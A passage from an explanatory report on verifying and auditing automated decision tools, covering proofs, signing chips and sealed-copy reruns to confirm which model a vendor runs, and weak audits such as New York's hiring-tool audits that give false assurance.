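The hash alone would not be enough because a vendor could publish the hash of one model and run another. Step 3 prevents this, but generating a proof takes far more computing than making the decision. The amount is manageable for a small scoring model but still very large for a large language model. A secure chip that signs a statement of which program it has loaded needs less computing, but requires trust in the chip's maker. A regulator could use even less computing by keeping a sealed copy of the tool and rerunning a random sample of past decisions. This works well if the tool always gives the same answer to the same case.

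None of these methods shows that the model works well. They also cover only the parts that the vendor includes. If the laboratory had committed to the formula for the likelihood ratio but not to the code that prepared the evidence, every proof would have been valid even though the program was still deleting locations. A proof that the model received a certain input also doesn't show that the input was accurate.

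### When a weak audit is worse than none

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an inadequate audit can give false assurance and so protect a bad system from scrutiny. In one of its examples, all of which come from outside automated scoring, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the period covered. The assessment measured Google against its own goals, which is easier than meeting a standard set by someone else.

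New York's audits of hiring tools could reassure people without good reason. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used only test data and marked every result green on its dashboard. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. An employer who reads "passed" has little reason to look further, and a rejected applicant may decide that a complaint is hopeless.

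The incomplete figures do not by themselves justify abolishing the city's audits, because without the audits nobody outside the companies would have even these figures to criticise. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, and the earlier figures disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions.
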